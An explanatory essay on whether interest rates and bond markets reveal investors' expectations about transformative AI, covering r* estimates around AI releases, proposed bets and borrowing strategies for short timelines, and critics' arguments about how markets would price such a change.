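Christensen and Rudebusch separate the two parts of the fall in yields by estimating r\*, the short-term real rate that investors expect in five to ten years, when temporary shocks have passed. Their estimates remove compensation for lending over long periods, and some also remove compensation for bonds that are harder to trade. They used three-day windows because unrelated news can affect yields over six weeks. Their four estimates of r\* fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, or 0.28 on average, in the windows around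 26 AI release dates up to September 2025. The inflation-linked yield for the same future period fell by about 0.63 points over the same days (an average of 0.0084 points a day over 75 days), but this fall was not statistically significant.

So a little under half of the fall was in expected real rates, which the tax explanation does not cover. This is the most awkward finding in the bond data for Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, because the movements go in the opposite direction to the one their theory predicts. However, the movements are far too small to show that investors expect no transformative AI.

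### The rise in real rates since 2022

Yields fell around AI releases but rose over the period as a whole. The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Halperin put the rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded on 31 March. Nominal long-term Treasury yields were at multiyear highs in early September, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026).

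Even if AI explained the whole rise to March, about 1.15 points, the authors' model would imply roughly a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, still well below what Cotra's timelines imply. Halperin thinks monetary policy and the fight against inflation are probably the main reasons long-term rates have climbed since the pandemic. He also says that even 5% growth, which would be astounding, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

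The timing supports him on AI. The 30-year real yield was still below zero in March 2022, and most of its climb to 1.6% that year came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Christensen and Rudebusch find a similar pattern in r\*, which rose by 1.16 percentage points on average from its lows in 2020 and 2021 to September 2025, mostly between 2021 and 2023.

It is harder to show that the Federal Reserve was responsible. In three-day windows around the Fed's meetings, r\* fell by a total of 0.23 points. These windows were worth checking because most of the long decline in interest rates before 2020 had occurred in them. Monetary policy may still have mattered, because investors can change their expectations of future policy on other days, such as when new inflation figures come out. Monetary policy can also raise long yields without changing r\*, which is meant to exclude temporary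 effects.

Public debt explains the rise in r\* a little better. Christensen and Rudebusch list 52 pieces of fiscal news, including budget votes, election results and official cost estimates. Around these dates r\* rose by 0.23 points, a fifth of its total rise, though the average daily change is not statistically significant. Over the same period, the CBO's projection of federal debt ten years ahead rose by about 20% of GDP.

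They call the rest of the rise a puzzle. Their method works best for news that arrives on a known day, but they acknowledge that investors may learn about debt and AI gradually, from company results, rumours and the spread of the technology. They also suggest looking abroad, since r\* appears to have risen in many countries. Rachel (2025), whose work they draw on, considers a case in which Asian exporters and oil producers hold fewer Western assets, which quickly raises r\*. In his analysis, an AI boom would also raise r\* by increasing demand for capital, although uncertainty about the technology could push it back down.

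Demand for capital is already visible in the bond market. Thomas Urano of the investment firm Sage Advisory told BNN Bloomberg (2026) that AI investment was running at $750 billion to $850 billion a year and would approach $1 trillion in 2027. Halperin mentions a Meta bond of about $27 billion and thinks such borrowing is probably raising interest rates. Fund managers agree in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026). Yulia Alekseeva of MissionSquare Investments says that corporate bonds are competing directly with long-term Treasuries for buyers, but that the corporate market is too small for investors to switch completely.

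MSCI is more doubtful about the size of the effect. New AI debt pushes up Treasury yields most when investors see the two as close substitutes. Since autumn 2025, many large technology companies have had to pay a wider margin over Treasuries, which makes their bonds less like government debt.

If this borrowing raises real rates, AI is raising them through investment, not by making people save less because they expect to become rich or to die soon. A company will borrow to build a data centre if it expects the computing power to earn more than the interest, which can happen even in an economy growing by 2% or 3% a year.

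## Whether investors would price in transformative AI

Low interest rates are evidence of long timelines only if investors who expected transformative AI would push rates up. If markets are efficient, a few well-informed investors with enough money can correct a price, because they can keep profiting until it is right. Chow and colleagues call this no more radical than supply and demand, because investors who think a bond costs too much will sell it until the price no longer seems too high.

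They give two examples of investors working out a secret. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the stock market seems to have identified the company responsible before anyone had released definitive information. In 1954, after the US announced its hydrogen bomb tests, the share price of lithium producers rose by 461%, while shares in producers of other candidate metals stayed flat. Armen Alchian, an economist at the think tank RAND, concluded that the bomb contained lithium. His superiors, who apparently knew he was right, suppressed his paper.

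On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Halperin also cited research on CIA-backed coups during the Cold War. Shares in companies that stood to gain rose before the attempts, apparently because insiders traded on leaks. But he warned against reading too much into such anecdotes. In each case, some people already knew the answer or could soon find out. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and someone who bets against a 30-year bond may have to wait decades.

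Chow and colleagues also mention a difficulty that the economist Eugene Fama described in 1970. You can't tell whether a price is right without a theory of what it should be, so every test of the market is also a test of the theory. Their own argument has the same difficulty, because a low 30-year rate could mean that transformative AI is far off, that investors are wrong, or that investors do not behave as the Ramsey rule assumes.

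### Betting on higher rates

Mazlish and his co-authors challenge anyone who expects transformative AI soon to bet on it. When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value, so the simplest bet is to borrow long-term government bonds, sell them and buy them back later at a lower price. A bond's "duration" is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when rates rise by one point.

Privately held US government bonds had an average duration of about four years and were worth about $17 trillion. A three-point rise in rates would therefore cut their value by about 12%, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to run would account for 55% of that loss. The authors assumed that only those bonds would be affected and rounded the result down to $1 trillion. Bondholders would lose that much, but no single trader could make that much, because prices would fall as traders sold.

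For a single investor, the same rise would cut the value of a fund of inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years by about 60%. A fund that bets against long ordinary bonds with threefold leverage would gain 162%. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was unimpressed because 162% over ten years is about 10% a year, roughly what shares had returned, and the leveraged fund had lost about 85% over the previous decade. Assuming even odds of winning 162% or losing 80%, he put the expected return at 5% or 6% a year. Those odds give about 3.5%, since $10,000 would grow to an average of $14,100 over the ten years. Another commenter replied that the gain could come within a year if investors changed their minds quickly. The bet is therefore attractive only to someone who expects them to do so.

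The 30-year real yield has risen since the authors proposed the bet, from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.7% in May 2026, the figure Wachter and Wachter (2026) use in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. That rise would cut the price of a bond fund with a 20-year duration by about 22%. But whoever borrows the bonds has to pay the owner the income the bonds would have earned. If the real yield averaged 2% and inflation 3%, this would come to about 17% over the period. The bet would have made about 5% before fees, plus any interest on the cash from the sale. Rates moved in the right direction, but too slowly to make the bet very profitable.

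Even a large profit from betting that yields will rise would not show that AI was the cause, because monetary policy and public debt can also raise them. The bet could also lose money even if investors took AI seriously, because other forces can push yields down. For example, Christensen and Rudebusch cite Miran's 2025 argument that tariffs were putting strong downward pressure on the natural rate. Halperin suggests checking whether chipmakers' shares and professional growth forecasts rise along with interest rates, though this would help only if investors expected aligned AI.

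Investors with short timelines have mostly chosen shares. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose debates with Halperin inspired the original post, later started a hedge fund called Situational Awareness. Halperin said in 2025 that it reportedly had $1.5 billion and had returned 47%. Aschenbrenner has cited the work of Chow and colleagues and expects interest rates to rise eventually. In a reply to critics, Chow and colleagues agreed that shares might be a good way to profit from short timelines, even if share prices are a poor way to measure timelines.

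### Borrowing now

The second trade is to borrow at today's rates and spend the money, for example on AI safety research. Mazlish and his coauthors give the example of a 50% chance of extinction next year, which would make borrowing worthwhile at any interest rate below 100%. Unlike the bet on bonds, this trade does not depend on other investors changing their minds.

The same reasoning applies to longer loans. Suppose a charity sees a 50% chance of extinction within ten years and borrows for ten years at a real rate of 3%. It will owe $1.34 for each dollar borrowed, but expects to repay 67 cents on average. Mazlish and his coauthors call this "impatient philanthropy", in contrast to Trammell's "patient philanthropy". Trammell argued that donors who value future people as much as present ones should let their money earn interest for a long time. People with short timelines discount the future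 more heavily than the market does, so they should borrow and spend now instead.

In practice, few people can borrow this way. One commenter pointed out that nobody will make an unsecured loan for consumption or donations if most of it is due after 15 years or more. Zach Groff replied that large institutions could sell bonds they already own. But the commenter lexande doubted that they would, because a pension fund manager would gain nothing personally, and regulations require many banks and pension funds to hold government bonds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, said he would not advise borrowing for AI safety until timelines were plainly shorter, long-term loans were available and there was something useful to spend the money on.

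If those who expect transformative AI can't borrow much, they can't do much to raise interest rates either.

### What traders believe and how much money they have

A commenter on the 2023 post thought it treated market prices as slightly mystical. Prices combine the thinking of traders, and the commenter believed that traders had no probability of transformative AI in mind. In the commenter's view, trading firms' internal messages would contain no discussion of how AI timelines affect interest rates.

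A trader at a large hedge fund agreed that nobody in the interest-rate markets was talking about AI causing a huge rise in growth. The trader added that these markets rarely price in events more than a year or two ahead, partly because a war or a pandemic could ruin the bet before then. The Federal Reserve would also cut rates and buy bonds if a speculative rise in yields threatened the economy. The prospect of Fed intervention is a good reason for a trader not to make the bet, but it does not explain low 30-year yields, because a central bank can hold rates down for only a few years.

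Chow and colleagues replied that anyone trying to beat the market thinks they have noticed something others have missed, so the objection would rule out every attempt to do so. They also named investors who had thought about AI. Cathie Wood, an asset manager, expected AGI within 6 to 12 years, and Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the basis that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. But Wood and Son are best known for investing in technology companies, so their views need not have affected bond prices. If bond traders had never considered whether transformative AI was near, low yields in 2023 did not reflect their judgment about it.

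That is harder to believe now. Halperin said in 2025 that very few people in finance had been thinking about transformative AI two or three years earlier, but that investment banks were now studying AI's effect on long-run growth. Their average ten-year growth forecasts had barely changed, though some individual forecasters were much more optimistic. In February 2026, a Citrini essay about a scenario in which AI destroys white-collar jobs by 2028 spread so widely that some people blamed it for a fall in share prices. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the episode showed how forward-looking financial markets are.

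People who take AI seriously can't move market prices if they have too little money. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, noted that most people did not expect AGI within 30 years, and thought that anyone who already knew this learned nothing new from the market. Halperin strongly disagreed, arguing that prices depend on the "marginal trader", who is undecided between buying and selling, and that well-informed people have the most to gain from trading. For example, few people knew that hydrogen bombs contained lithium, yet the share price moved.

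Shah asked how prices could reflect a belief that most wealthy investors rejected, since those investors would trade against it. Another commenter imagined that investors with $1 trillion came to expect AGI soon and tried to buy shares in AI and chip companies. They could afford only a small part of those industries, and investors who disagreed would sell to them long before prices reached the level the buyers thought right.

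Halperin answered that prices can change without much trading. If you see an informed person trying to buy, you may raise your own estimate and refuse to sell at the old price. This works well for a secret, such as the use of lithium in a bomb, but less well for AI, where most of the evidence is public and people disagree about what it means. A sceptic therefore has little reason to raise their estimate just because an enthusiast wants to buy.

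### Bets that pay too late

Yudkowsky argued that even certainty about the future would not make the bet profitable. If you learned for sure that everyone would die in 2030, you could stop saving for retirement, but you would profit from bonds only if other traders came to agree with you before then. He doubted that they would, even in the last week. A trader who believed the end was near would go on holiday rather than make the bet, because "if you're right, you're dead and not paid", and if you're wrong, you lose your job.

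Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, made the argument more precise and extended it to aligned AI. He imagined a machine that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. By then its owner will be dead or so rich that $100 hardly matters, so the machine is worth nothing on the last day. Nobody should pay for it the day before, or the day before that, unless they hope to sell it to someone who has not worked this out. For the same reason, Jakob argued, informed investors who expect transformative AI will not bet on it and will just spend a little more.

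He thought that such spending could not move interest rates. Global balance sheets are worth at least $500 trillion, so tens of millions of people would have to save less for rates to move. He concluded that interest rates are more like a poll of the upper middle class in the US and Europe than of the best-informed investors.

However, the machine resembles a long-term bond as much as a bet against one, because a bond that matures after transformative AI arrives also pays out when money hardly matters. Informed investors should therefore be unwilling to hold such a bond, and if they owned most of the bonds, their selling would push yields up. Jakob's argument works because most bonds belong to people who do not expect transformative AI, so it again depends on how much money the believers have.

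The authors had already accepted that the bet fails if unaligned AI kills everyone before the market can react. They thought this required both an extremely fast takeoff and great scepticism about markets. Another commenter thought it more likely that growth and danger would both increase for some time before any catastrophe, in which case interest rates would rise and the bet would pay off in time. In Jakob's scenario, which he considered less exotic, transformative AI might be ten years away and most people might realise it only one to three years before it arrived. Joel Becker, another commenter, found it odd to be confident that the few traders needed to move prices would miss such a change for so long.

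Carl Shulman, a researcher who later worked with Aschenbrenner's fund, disagreed with Jakob's claim that short timelines offer no way to profit. He noted that people who foresaw AI progress had already made a lot of money from Nvidia, DeepMind and OpenAI. Such investments can gain value even if AI later kills everyone, as long as enough investors still expect ownership to matter. But he agreed that interest rates are a poor and slow indicator compared with AI shares. He added that investors such as Wood controlled too little money to set prices even in the chip industry, let alone in the much larger bond market.

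### How fast investors reacted to Covid-19

The bet can pay only if investors notice early enough what is happening, and commenters disagreed about whether Covid-19 showed that they would. One said share prices had moved in line with rational expectations, since the Dow Jones levelled off in early January 2020 and began to crash on 20 February, three weeks before the general public grew alarmed. Yudkowsky replied, "I was there and remember watching this not happen."

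Others in the thread had worried sooner. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum had warned about the virus on 26 January. By 6 February, a commenter who wrote about it for Vox had been discussing with housemates what to stockpile. Yudkowsky pointed out that some people had bought options that pay when shares fall and made large profits.

A commenter who had thought the market was slow to react to Covid changed their mind after looking at a timeline of cases. On 21 February, for the first time, at least three countries besides China each recorded ten or more new cases in a day. Investors may have been waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading internationally. Early warnings were also less common than people remembered. In a forecasting tournament in mid-January, only one participant thought it more likely than not that Covid would kill 10,000 people.

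Even by the critics' account, the market reacted to Covid only a few weeks late. Such a delay would hardly matter if AI took years to transform the economy, but it could matter a great deal if the change took months. Covid was also an easier test, since pandemics had happened before and bets on this one paid off within weeks. Yudkowsky concluded instead that foreseeing the pandemic was not enough to trade interest rates well, because he knew of nobody who had predicted the whole sequence of a crash, a steeper recovery and then high inflation.

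### What AI investment implies

Technology companies are spending as if they expect AI to be extremely valuable. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter report forecasts of $755 billion for 2026 and estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027. They ask how much more productive AI would have to become for this spending to break even.

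Wachter and Wachter treat the 2022 spending as just enough to replace worn-out equipment. If a quarter of it wears out each year, the companies started with $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion of equipment. From 2024 to 2027 they will spend about $2.45 trillion, part of which replaces old equipment. After allowing for this, Wachter and Wachter find that the companies are acting as if the best amount of equipment to own had become 2.7 times as large. In their model, that means the AI sector has become 2.7 times as productive.

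This jump alone would make the economy about 5% larger by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then suppose a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. One more jump would raise the total gain to about 20%, and two would raise it to 58%. The 50% represents maximum uncertainty and does not come from the investment data.

Wachter and Wachter's result for interest rates is much less dramatic. Even when AI dominates the economy and long-run growth averages about 7% a year, the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the equity premium rises by about three points. The risk-free rate rises so little because growth depends on rare jumps that may not come, and risk-averse investors want safe assets in case they don't. In the main case, risk aversion is set at 3. When it is set at 1, which also makes investors' preferences match those in the 2023 model by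 Mazlish and his co-authors, the rate rises by almost two points. Wachter and Wachter add that faster growth would make US government debt safer, which could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in yields.

Heavy investment in AI is therefore compatible with fairly low bond yields. This weakens the case for treating low yields as evidence against an ordinary AI boom. It has less bearing on 30% growth, and the model leaves out extinction. The spending also doesn't prove that a boom is coming. Wachter and Wachter accept that it could be a bubble, or that each company may be investing as if it will win a market that they can't all win. The companies have much better information about AI than most bond investors, but also more reason to be optimistic.

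### Halperin's later versions of the argument

Halperin has narrowed the claim since 2023, when he and his co-authors concluded that markets did not put high odds on transformative AI even 30 to 50 years away. In the 2025 interview, he said that interest rates had been most useful as evidence before ChatGPT, when far fewer people were studying AI timelines. He was "substantially more bullish" than the market and had shifted at least half of his working time from traditional macroeconomics to the economics of AI.

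He also accepted that markets are worse at judging the distant future. Four years before a US presidential election, betting markets often give hopeless candidates a real chance, because betting against them ties up a trader's money for years. So he uses interest rates mainly as evidence against very short timelines, such as those of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected AGI in about 2027 or 2028. But Yudkowsky's and Jakob's objection is also strongest for very short timelines, since investors would have so little time to enjoy their winnings. Halperin granted that rates might not move if a company developed AI in complete secrecy, or if a separate robot economy developed without making people richer.

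By March 2026 Mazlish was describing interest rates as a "simple gut check" that rules out only the most extreme growth in the near future. He thought growth of even 10% a year would raise rates a lot, and that investors did not expect growth that fast within five or ten years, or perhaps even 20. A surge like the dot-com boom of the late 1990s would be consistent with current rates, and he thought much faster growth was quite possible in the longer run if AI came close to automating all human work.
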